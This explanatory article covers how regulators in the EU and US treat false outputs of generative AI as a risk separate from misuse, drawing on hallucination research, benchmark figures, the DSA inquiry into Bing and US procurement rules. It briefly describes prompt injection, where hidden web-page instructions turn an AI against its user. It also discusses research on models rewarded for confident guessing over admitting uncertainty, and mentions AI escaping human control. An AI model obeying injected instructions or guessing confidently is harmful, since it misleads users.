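# Why policymakers regulate the errors of generative AI as well as its misuse

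## Errors and deliberate misuse as two kinds of AI risk

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Its best-known form is the chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, which runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge collections of text until it can continue almost any piece of writing. People can use these systems to do harm, and the systems can also produce false statements that nobody wanted. Early worries about text generators centred on misuse. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, regulators, courts and legislatures in Europe, the United States and China have come to treat these errors as a separate problem, with proposals for disclosing, correcting and reporting them.

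An error here is a false or misleading output that neither the developer nor the user intended. A hallucination is an error in which the system presents invented content as fact; the US standards body NIST calls it confabulation. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as fraud, disinformation or weapons work. A provider is a company that develops a system or puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work or service.

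In a plain case of misuse in China, swindlers used AI-generated video to pose as the actor Jin Dong, and the video worked as they intended. Fans, mostly older women, believed they were in a private relationship with him, and some sent money. Jin spoke publicly about the swindlers in March 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field.

Generative AI can cause harm that nobody intended. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his flight, which the airline did not allow. He relied on this when he booked, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, lists false fare policies of this kind among its examples of hallucination.

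Some cases involve both error and misuse. Suppose a chatbot's answer wrongly includes a fraud conviction for a council candidate, and a rival who knows it is false posts the answer online. A rule that covered only the provider's error or only the rival's misuse would leave part of the harm unaddressed. Misuse can also cause the error. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page so that an AI system reading the page acts against its own user.

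### Why language models produce confident falsehoods

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for first author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

One explanation for factual errors in generative AI starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict likely text. The model learns spelling from patterns that recur millions of times, but there is no such pattern from which to work out a person's birthday. If an obscure person's date of birth never appears in the training text, the model has still learnt what a birthday looks like, so it can produce a date in the right form without any information about the real one.

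The mathematics turns on an easier task. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and sort it. Any language model can serve as the sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues proved that

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting mistakes) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ is the gap between the model and its training text in how much probability falls on statements above the threshold. For birthdays the term |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero as well. That leaves the sorting mistakes. A model with no means of telling real birthdays from invented ones sorts about half of them wrongly, and twice a half is nearly everything.

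The bound holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. According to a related result, in a simplified setting, the rate of hallucination after pretraining should be at least the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models make few errors on the capitals of countries, which occur many times.

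Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such falsehoods, but most of the tests they use reward guessing. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while declining to answer scores nothing. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave partial credit at best. Since developers choose models and training methods by their scores, they end up choosing the ones that guess. Human raters also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how people who grade answers for training often prefer fluent, confident ones, and how the scoring system built on their grades reproduces that preference.

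A later version of the theory, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. It proposed "open rubric" tests, in which each question states the penalty for a wrong answer. It also illustrated the problem with real results from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than its GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors.

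Researchers also tested four leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. Under ordinary scoring, this check reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would drop it. When the question included the scoring rules, every model scored higher with the check than without it, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. (With no penalty, the instructions forbade declining, so each model used the check to pick the better of its two answers.) When a wrong answer lost three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

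The experiment shows that different tests would reward a known remedy. It does not measure how much of today's hallucination the old tests have caused, so that part of the theory still rests on an argument from incentives, though a good one. Three of the four authors were affiliated with OpenAI, and blaming the whole field's tests is convenient for a provider.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* treats some baseline rate as guaranteed and says incentives to guess make it worse. Kalai and colleagues reply with a trivial counterexample, a program that never hallucinates because it has a database of known answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's plain-language summary of their 2025 paper, grants that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some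 questions have no available answer, but holds that a model can always decline to answer. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a system that must answer every question will get some wrong, while one that may decline can make fewer errors by being less helpful. How often a system declines is partly the provider's decision, and regulators can set rules for that decision.

### From fear of misuse to concern about errors

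*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018 by 26 researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere, forecast how criminals and governments might use AI for hacking, physical attacks and propaganda. It considered only deliberate harm. A year later OpenAI built GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs, and held back the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages through 2019, ending with the full model that November. OpenAI also reported that GPT-2 sometimes wrote false things, such as descriptions of fires burning under water, but it treated this as a flaw in the product and not as a reason to delay the release.

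ChatGPT made the user the reader most likely to be deceived by a model's output. Few people would have asked GPT-2 about their taxes or their medication, but millions began asking ChatGPT, which answered direct questions in fluent prose. OpenAI's launch announcement listed plausible but incorrect answers first among the chatbot's limitations. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people a week were using leading AI systems by early 2026.

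The usual account, in which concern about misuse came before concern about errors, fits text generators better than AI policy in general. The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* noted that policy work on AI had until then paid more attention to unintended harms, such as biased algorithms, than to malicious use.

European law required accuracy well before ChatGPT. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required personal data to be accurate since 2018. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 would have required providers of high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to state that level, and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

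The draft EU AI Act made no provision for a single product that answers questions about everything. Its heavier duties depended on what a provider intended a system for. *Regulating under Uncertainty* (G'sell, 2024), a survey of AI laws around the world, explains that under the final Act a system for medicine, hiring or border control must be accurate, while an ordinary chatbot falls into a lighter class whose main duty is to make clear that users are dealing with AI and to label what it generates. Negotiators later added rules for general-purpose models, which underlie chatbots. On G'sell's account, these rules cover documentation, training data and copyright, with testing, risk mitigation and incident reporting for the most powerful models. The accuracy duty stayed with the high-risk uses. The calls for accuracy after 2022 therefore extended an existing demand to software that people consult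 for any purpose.

### How policy bodies classify the two

Policy bodies now discuss errors alongside misuse. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that advises governments, opens its web page on the risks of generative AI with "concerns about misuse and errors". It describes hallucination as unintentional and covers fabricated images and disinformation under a separate heading. Its explanation of hallucination is a little too simple because it mentions only answers missing from the training data, while the theory of Kalai and colleagues also predicts errors on facts that appear only once in that data.

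The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, treats misuse and errors as separate kinds of risk. Its first full edition (Bengio, 2025) sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the 2026 edition keeps these groups. Malicious use covers scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include hallucination, which the chapter on reliability discusses alongside failures of arithmetic and basic reasoning. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' short summary, *International AI safety report 2026*, also lists malicious use and malfunction one after the other.

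"Malfunction", however, is a much broader term than "error". It also includes faulty computer code, AI agents that take a wrong action, and scenarios in which AI systems escape human control. A government that announces a policy on AI malfunctions may mean any of these, and a rule about false statements does little to address most of them.

Bengio and colleagues also explain that AI failures raise concerns that human mistakes do not, because they are novel, hard to predict and potentially large in scale, and because people readily trust an answer that sounds confident. The report covers these failures in a separate chapter but makes no policy recommendations, so policymakers themselves made the decision to regulate them separately.

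### What the 2026 error rates measure

The most frequently quoted figures, from Stanford HAI, are hallucination rates of 22% to 94% across 26 leading models. They do not mean that up to 94% of a chatbot's answers are false.

The numbers come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, software, business and other fields, which they made hard enough that only an expert would know the answer. The models work from memory, with no web search, under instructions to answer only if confident. Another AI model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is then

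incorrect ÷ (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining or answering in part, on the questions it doesn't answer correctly. In the first round of results, xAI's Grok 4 answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 64%. It therefore answered about 39% of all questions wrongly (64% of the remaining 61%), roughly as many as it got right. A low rate doesn't guarantee knowledge, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate of 26% was one of the best on Stanford HAI's list, but the model answered only 16% of questions correctly in that first round, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones.

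The measures can give very different results. Suppose that, of 100 questions, model A gets 85 right and 15 wrong, while model B gets 75 right and 5 wrong and declines 20. A has the higher accuracy, but B has the lower error rate, 5% against 15%. On the AA-Omniscience formula, wrong answers are 100% of A's non-correct responses but 20% of B's. B's error rate is 5 in 80, or 6.25%, if we count only the questions it answered.

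Real models come in such pairs. Early November 2026 figures from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revised and harder version of the test, allow the same calculations for two of the leading models, with some rounding.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Wrong as a share of non-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 15 | 0 | 100% |
| Model B | 75 | 5 | 20 | 20% |
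| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 | 11% |

Anthropic could truthfully advertise its model as more accurate, while Google could truthfully say that its own makes fewer errors. A disclosure rule must therefore specify which measure providers report, or each provider will choose the one that favors its model.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the revised test, at 4%. A year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score on the original test but a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The questions differ, but the revision removed ones that had become too easy, which is unlikely to explain such a large fall. Models have become much better at declining to answer. This fits the view that providers can train away confident guessing, and it means Stanford HAI's range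 already describes an older generation of models.

Error rates vary just as much with the task. In a separate test that Stanford HAI also covers, the top 15 models introduced something false between 1.8% and 5.4% of the time when summarising news articles. A lawyer who wants a summary of a document she supplies and a patient who asks about a rare disease face different risks, and a single published rate would mislead one of them. Error rates also do not measure how serious the errors are. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions, a figure that excludes harmless errors.

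The range has already misled readers. Stanford HAI's list of highlights mixes it with results from KaBLE, a separate test that measures whether models can distinguish what a user believes from what is true. The United Nations University then presented 22% to 94% as the KaBLE result. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026), a proposal for automated oversight of AI in companies, quotes the range as evidence of a governance failure without defining it.

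### Reasons for treating errors separately

Four plausible claims support the idea that errors need their own rules, though each can be challenged with actual cases.

The law can deter carelessness as well as deliberate misuse. Criminal law can threaten a swindler who uses AI to impersonate an actor. Errors involve no such intent, and nobody at Air Canada meant for its chatbot to mislead a grieving customer. But if providers choose how readily a model guesses, and deployers choose whether to check its output, liability can influence both decisions.

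Errors also occur in ordinary use and can affect anyone who asks a question, so blocking malicious users does not protect most of the people at risk. It is harder to establish how much harm these errors cause. Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. These totals include both scams and malfunctions. The database also draws disproportionately on English-language media and prominent cases, and it is unlikely to include cases in which someone quietly acts on a wrong answer.

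Another claim is that users often cannot recognize an error, since an invented date looks like a real one. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built around concepts that do not exist, draws on earlier findings that models fabricate most about rare subjects. It also notes that people turn to models in medicine and law because they lack the expertise to check the answers. If users cannot recognize errors, a general notice that answers may be wrong helps little, because it does not identify which answers are wrong. The claim is weaker for professionals who could look up a source in a minute but do not.

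The last claim is that the provider holds the evidence, because only the provider can see how often its product fails across millions of conversations. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. Disclosure has recently declined. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates what AI companies publish about their models, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. Outsiders can measure some errors with benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience, but they can test only the questions they think to ask. They cannot see which wrong answers users received or what those users did next.

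## The European Commission's questions about chatbots and elections

On 14 March 2024, less than three months before the European Parliament elections, the European Commission asked eight large online services how they were limiting the risks of generative AI: Bing, Google Search, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X. The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines. In its requests, the Commission listed hallucinations as well as viral deepfakes and attempts to influence elections, according to Irish Legal News' *EU asks online platforms how they're minimising AI risks*. The companies had until 5 April to answer the questions about elections and 26 April to answer the rest, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported.

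Microsoft replied for Bing but left out some internal documents and data. On 17 May the Commission made its request legally binding and gave the company until 27 May to supply them. According to the European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024), the Commission suspected Bing of breaching the Act through two features, an image generator and the chatbot Copilot in Bing, formerly Bing Chat. It was concerned about hallucinations, deepfakes and automated manipulation that can mislead voters. If Microsoft missed the deadline, the Commission could fine it up to 1% of its annual worldwide turnover and add periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. The request was a step in an investigation, and the Commission had not found that Microsoft broke the law.

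### How the Digital Services Act covers errors

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them as "very large". The heavier duties of the EU AI Act instead depend mostly on what a system is for.

Under Article 34, a very large service must assess the "systemic risks" it creates in the EU at least once a year. These include negative effects on elections and public debate, the spread of illegal content, and harm to children. Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks.

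The Act covers risks that come from a service's design or functioning, such as a chatbot telling voters the wrong election date, as well as risks that come from how people use it, such as a campaign using the chatbot to write thousands of fake posts. The company has to assess both, and the Commission doesn't need to show that anyone intended to mislead voters.

Article 35 leaves companies a wide choice of measures, so the Commission issued guidelines on elections in late March 2024, between its two requests to Microsoft. It recommended that services that generate content base election information on reliable sources, such as electoral authorities, and check that quotations and references match the originals. It also recommended an accuracy notice, which warns users that an answer may be wrong, and a suggestion to consult official sources. It advised companies to try to provoke failures before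 release, measure how accurately their systems answered election questions, and keep monitoring the results. Other recommendations, such as watermarks and labels, dealt mainly with deepfakes. The guidelines were not binding, but a company that chose different measures had to show the Commission that they worked equally well.

### What Bing told Swiss and German voters

Public evidence about Bing's election answers already existed. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *Generative AI and elections* (2023) describes a test that the two European non-profits ran from 21 August to 2 October 2023, before the Swiss federal election and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse. With help from political scientists and journalists, they wrote 3,515 questions about how to vote, who was standing, what the polls showed and what the parties wanted. They used automated browsers with Swiss and German internet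 addresses to question Bing Chat on its default settings. Bing's defences against automated access disrupted the test, and the researchers could ask only 867 of the questions, some many times. They collected 5,759 answers, and thirteen coders graded 1,374 of them.

The coders found factual errors in 420 answers, or 31%. Another 538 evaded the question and 416 were accurate. Bing gave wrong election dates and invented corruption allegations against candidates. It repeatedly named Volker Bouffier as the conservatives' lead candidate in Hesse, although he had retired from politics more than a year earlier.

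The results varied by language. The last column below gives the share of direct (non-evasive) answers that were wrong.

| Language | Answers graded | Accurate | Evasive | Wrong | Wrong as a share of direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 792 | 28% | 35% | 37% | 57% |
| French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% | 56% |
| English | 259 | 52% | 28% | 20% | 28% |
| All | 1,374 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 50% |

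Bing's answers were wrong less often in French (24%) than in German (37%) because it evaded more questions in French. When it answered directly, it was wrong about equally often in both languages.

The coders counted a correct answer as evasive if it warned that the information might be incomplete. The true share of correct answers was therefore probably higher than 30%, and the last column probably makes Bing look worse than it was. The Commission's guidelines later asked companies for similar warnings. A single coder graded most answers and consulted a second only when unsure, so there was no check on how consistently the coders applied the rules.

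Bing's answers to the same question also changed from day to day. When asked on 21 August who was running in Hesse, Bing named two outdated candidates. It got the candidates right on 24 August but was wrong again a week later. It answered this question correctly in about a fifth of thirteen attempts. Its answers to the questions the researchers repeated daily did not improve as the elections approached, although more information became available.

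AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics reported some of the errors to Microsoft, which said it had corrected some answers. A month later, the two groups asked Bing Chat those questions again, along with 14 that Microsoft had not seen, and found little change. Microsoft advised people to use a stricter setting called "Precise" for sensitive topics, but Bing Chat opened in "Balanced" mode by default, and most voters would probably never have changed it.

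Later tests also had weaknesses. For Correctiv's *Don't bother asking AI about the EU elections* (2024), journalists asked Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT twelve questions in German, English and Russian. They concluded that chatbots were not a reliable source of political information, but only some of the questions were about the elections. Google disputed another test, AlgorithmWatch's *In the run-up to the German federal state elections*, because the researchers had reached Gemini through an interface for software developers. Google said that its app and website would not have given the same answers, and that Gemini had blocked election questions as intended in the company's own tests.

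### The broadcasters' test of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a larger test in 2025, covering news in general. Their *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions, such as whether Donald Trump could run for a third term, came from audience searches. Journalists at the broadcasters graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. They assessed each answer's accuracy, sources and context, whether it separated fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own.

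The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, a figure that includes problems other than false statements. The most common problem, in 31% of answers, was sourcing, which includes giving no sources. Significant problems with accuracy, including inaccurate quotations, affected 20%.

Gemini had the worst overall result, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. But it did best on factual accuracy. Journalists found significant factual problems in 14% of its answers, against 16% for Perplexity, 18% for Copilot and 20% for ChatGPT. Gemini's overall result was so poor because 72% of its answers had serious sourcing problems. It also did worst on quotations. A regulator who relied on the overall figure would mistakenly identify Gemini as the assistant most likely to get its facts wrong.

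The broadcasters had a stake in the outcome, since they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. They told the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users would do, and temporarily removed the technical blocks that keep AI systems off their websites. Project teams checked every problem a journalist had rated significant. This guards against harsh grading, but it would not catch errors the journalists missed.

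The figures are also getting old, since the broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025, when ChatGPT's free version still ran on GPT-4o. The share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own tests had already fallen from 51% in its first round to 37%. The EBU was still using the 45% figure in July 2026, when it called for enforceable accountability for the accuracy of AI-generated news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

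### Whether wrong answers affect elections

Both tests measured answers, not their effect on voters, and a few wrong answers are hard to link to any election result. A person who gets the wrong date from Bing may well see the right one on a poster or in official post. Chatbots are also a minor source of news. In the Reuters Institute's annual surveys, 7% of people used them for news in 2025 and 10% in 2026. Neither group of researchers asked an ordinary search engine the same questions, so their results don't show whether voters would have been better informed without a chatbot.

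The DSA requires companies to assess risk and does not require anyone to prove harm first. Article 34 covers "actual or foreseeable" negative effects, and the Commission can demand documents based on a suspicion. This approach makes sense because researchers can rarely isolate the effect of one source of information on an election, and any proof would arrive after the vote. Microsoft could also find out much more easily than outsiders how many people in Hesse had asked Bing about the candidates.

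The reply justifies the Commission's questions better than it would justify fining a company for doing too little. The Act requires a company to consider how severe and how probable the harm is, and to take measures proportionate to the risk. The likely effect on voters therefore matters again when the Commission judges whether those measures were enough. The Commission could more easily make its case over a wrong election date, which could keep someone from voting, than over a misreported poll.

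The word "systemic" can also cause confusion because it is used in different senses. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics call Bing's errors systemic because they kept recurring, while the EBU and BBC use the word because the problems appeared in every language and assistant they tested. The DSA does not clearly define the term, but applies it to risks of harm to society from very large services. Recurring errors are evidence of such a risk, but they don't establish how large it is.

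### From Bing to ChatGPT

The Bing inquiry has produced no public finding. The European Commission's list of enforcement actions, updated on 24 July 2026, shows no formal proceedings against the search engine. The Commission sent Bing another request in September 2025, but it concerned financial scams. The list does include an investigation, opened in January 2026, into Grok, the chatbot built into X. That case began with misuse, following an outcry over sexualised images that users had made of real people.

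On 1 October 2024, Microsoft separated Copilot from Bing and launched it as a standalone consumer service, according to a footnote in Bing's transparency report (Microsoft, 2025). The Commission had designated Bing as a very large search engine but had never designated Copilot, so the chatbot it had asked about in May was no longer part of a designated service. Bing kept some AI search features.

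In October 2025 the Commission indicated that the Act could cover large AI models built into services the Commission had already designated, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. On that view, the Act could cover the AI summaries in Google Search, although liability for a false summary is a separate question. A stand-alone chatbot would need its own designation.

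On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. It was the first AI chatbot to come under the Act's strictest rules (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT responds to users' questions, including by searching the web (EMARKETER, *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to elections (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Breaches can bring fines of up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover.

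It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but that many conversations involve no web search. Someone who asks which candidates are standing in Hesse may get an answer based on current websites or only on the model's training data. An answer based only on training data is more likely to be out of date, and the Act may not fully apply to it. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to include in its risk assessment.

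The designation also gives researchers new rights to data. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics had to imitate voters with automated browsers and could ask only a quarter of their questions. Once the new duties apply, vetted researchers can request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and judge whether its measures against them are adequate. The data could help them learn how often people ask ChatGPT about an election and how often it misinforms them.

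## US federal guidance and purchasing rules on false outputs

The European Commission could demand answers from Microsoft because EU law binds very large online services. Two US federal documents instead address false output through advice and purchasing rules. In July 2024, under President Biden, a standards agency published voluntary guidance that treats false output as one of twelve risks of generative AI. A year later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only those language models that follow a "truth-seeking" principle.

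### Confabulation among NIST's twelve risks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile, adapts NIST's general framework for AI risk to systems that generate content. The risks it lists include confabulation and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A footnote gives one way to group the risks, borrowed partly from the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, with confabulation under malfunction and weapons information under misuse.

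NIST lists disinformation under a risk called "information integrity", which the footnote also places under misuse. Its description of that risk also covers accidental falsehoods, especially those that begin as confabulations. An invented quotation that people share in good faith therefore falls under both headings.

NIST defines confabulation as confidently stated but false content that may mislead users. The term also covers answers that depart from the material a user supplied or contradict the system's earlier statements in the conversation. If a chatbot summarises a patient's file and adds a symptom that the file doesn't mention, that is a confabulation even if the patient has the symptom. Some commenters had objected that the term "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software, although "confabulation" also comes from psychiatry.

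The profile warns that confabulation may need particularly close monitoring where organisations use generative AI in consequential decisions. Its example is a false summary of patient records that leads doctors to a wrong diagnosis or treatment. It adds that a system may invent reasoning or citations to support a wrong answer, which makes people more likely to trust that answer. NIST acknowledges that the overall scale of the harm is difficult to estimate.

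Several of NIST's suggested actions concern accuracy. It recommends that organisations set minimum performance thresholds and check that a system meets them before approving it for use. It also recommends comparing the system's output with answers known to be correct, and verifying the sources and citations it gives, both before release and during use. NIST does not specify the thresholds, so a hospital and a furniture shop can each choose their own. This is sensible, but it leaves the hardest decision to the organisation that wants to use the system.

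Many of the other actions concern provenance, the record of where content came from and who altered it. Provenance helps against deepfakes but much less against confabulation, because a reader who knows that a chatbot wrote a paragraph still doesn't know whether it is true.

In the profile's appendix on incident disclosure, NIST noted in 2024 that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents, and that public databases decided case by case what to record, some of them by the amount of media coverage. NIST defined an AI incident as one that contributes to harm, such as injury, a violation of rights or damage to property, so a false answer that someone catches before it does harm would not qualify. NIST encourages organisations to log and share incidents, and suggests that buyers ask vendors to notify them of serious ones. The profile is voluntary, unlike reporting duties such as those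 in the EU AI Act.

NIST was still revising the parent framework, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), in August 2026, according to the framework's website. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The list does not include confabulation. The Generative AI Profile also discusses misinformation and harmful bias, so NIST would probably have to change it as well to keep the two documents consistent.

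### The "truth-seeking" principle

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on the day the Action Plan appeared. The order tells agencies to buy only large language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", a model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Under "ideological neutrality", models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

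The duty to acknowledge uncertainty resembles the remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose, which is to stop rewarding models for guessing. But the duty applies when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and many hallucinations occur when reliable information exists and the model lacks it. For example, Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday is not disputed, so a model that makes up the date breaks the general duty to be truthful but does not clearly break the duty to acknowledge uncertainty.

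The order does not regulate the private market, and it states that the government should hesitate to regulate how commercial models work. The government can set requirements for the products it buys, which raises fewer First Amendment problems than requiring every chatbot to display a notice.

### What agencies must request from vendors

The White House's Office of Management and Budget turned the order into purchasing rules on 11 December 2025. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to write the two principles into every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, into existing ones. In each request for bids, an agency must ask for four things:

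- an acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses of the product
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials and guides
- a way for users to send the vendor feedback about outputs that violate the principles.

Most of this adds little to what a large developer already produces for its customers. The requirement most relevant to errors is the feedback channel, which can be a general email inbox.

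The memo, M-26-04, also lets an agency request more documentation when its planned use calls for it. The agency can ask for details of training that affects factual accuracy, the standing instructions on how a model should respond when information is incomplete, and the model's scores for accuracy and honesty on ambiguous and straightforward questions. It can also look for features that make a model cite its sources. Vought suggests that chatbots used by the public may need this extra documentation.

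These requests have force because agencies are supposed to make the relevant ones "material" to payment. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and the executive order makes the vendor pay for removing the system. The rules are optional for models under free open-source licences. They do not cover national security systems, though the memo encourages agencies to apply them there. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

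### How a false answer reaches the vendor

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, applies the memo and supplies a standard contract clause. Suppose a department employee asks a chatbot how long a supplier must keep its records, and it answers two years when the contract says three.

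An employee who notices a mistake can report it through a process that M-26-04 required every agency to create by 11 March 2026. M-26-04 also requires vendors to have a feedback channel, but it does not explicitly require agencies to pass employees' reports on to them. The Energy Department's clause closes this gap by requiring the contractor itself to sort, prioritize and address reports of factually incorrect output, and to give users a way to submit them.

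The contractor may be a reseller with no control over the model. Vought acknowledges that a reseller's ability to supply information or change the product depends on the developer's willingness to help. The Energy Department tries to solve this by extending its clause to subcontractors at every level, but that may not always work. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, a law firm's analysis of a similar draft clause from another agency, points out that some AI providers have no contract with the government and may not know they are supporting someone else's.

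The contractor must take corrective measures at its own expense once the government notifies it of "repeated or systemic" inaccuracies. A single wrong answer about record-keeping does not create a duty to fix the model. The measures can include reconfiguring the model, retraining it or updating its documentation, so the contractor might respond partly by warning users that the chatbot is unreliable on retention periods.

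If the department decides that the contractor has materially failed to comply with the clause, it can issue a written notice and set a deadline. After that, it can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation or pursue termination. It can also ask for periodic summaries of users' reports. These give the government a record of wrong answers that real users received, which outside researchers lack, although the record will omit errors that nobody recognized.

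The letter goes beyond the memo in some respects. Contracting staff should include minimum accuracy thresholds in their requirements, and systems must pass validation tests before use, but the Department of Energy doesn't specify the thresholds or the tests. The clause requires contractors to acknowledge that AI output is only advisory in government decisions with legal or other significant effects, which echoes NIST's warning about consequential decisions. The letter also requires AI systems to comply with guidance under NIST's risk framework, so guidance that is otherwise voluntary becomes a condition of doing business with the department.

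The letter has large exclusions. For now, it does not apply to management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of the department's national laboratories. The department says it needs further guidance for research. Common office software such as Word and Excel may also be exempt, even when it contains AI features.

### From a guarantee of truth to reasonable efforts

Under the executive order, models "shall be truthful". No current model could meet that standard if an agency applied it literally. Even Gemini 4 Carbon, which often declines to answer, gets some questions wrong. Agencies have therefore had to decide how much truthfulness they can demand in a contract.

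The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, drafted an AI contract clause in March 2026 and revised it in June. The March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance with the "unbiased AI principles", and the June draft removed that qualification, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, shows that the proposed clause kept the order's language on truthfulness and uncertainty. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of the revised draft, and the principles were among the disputed provisions (Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

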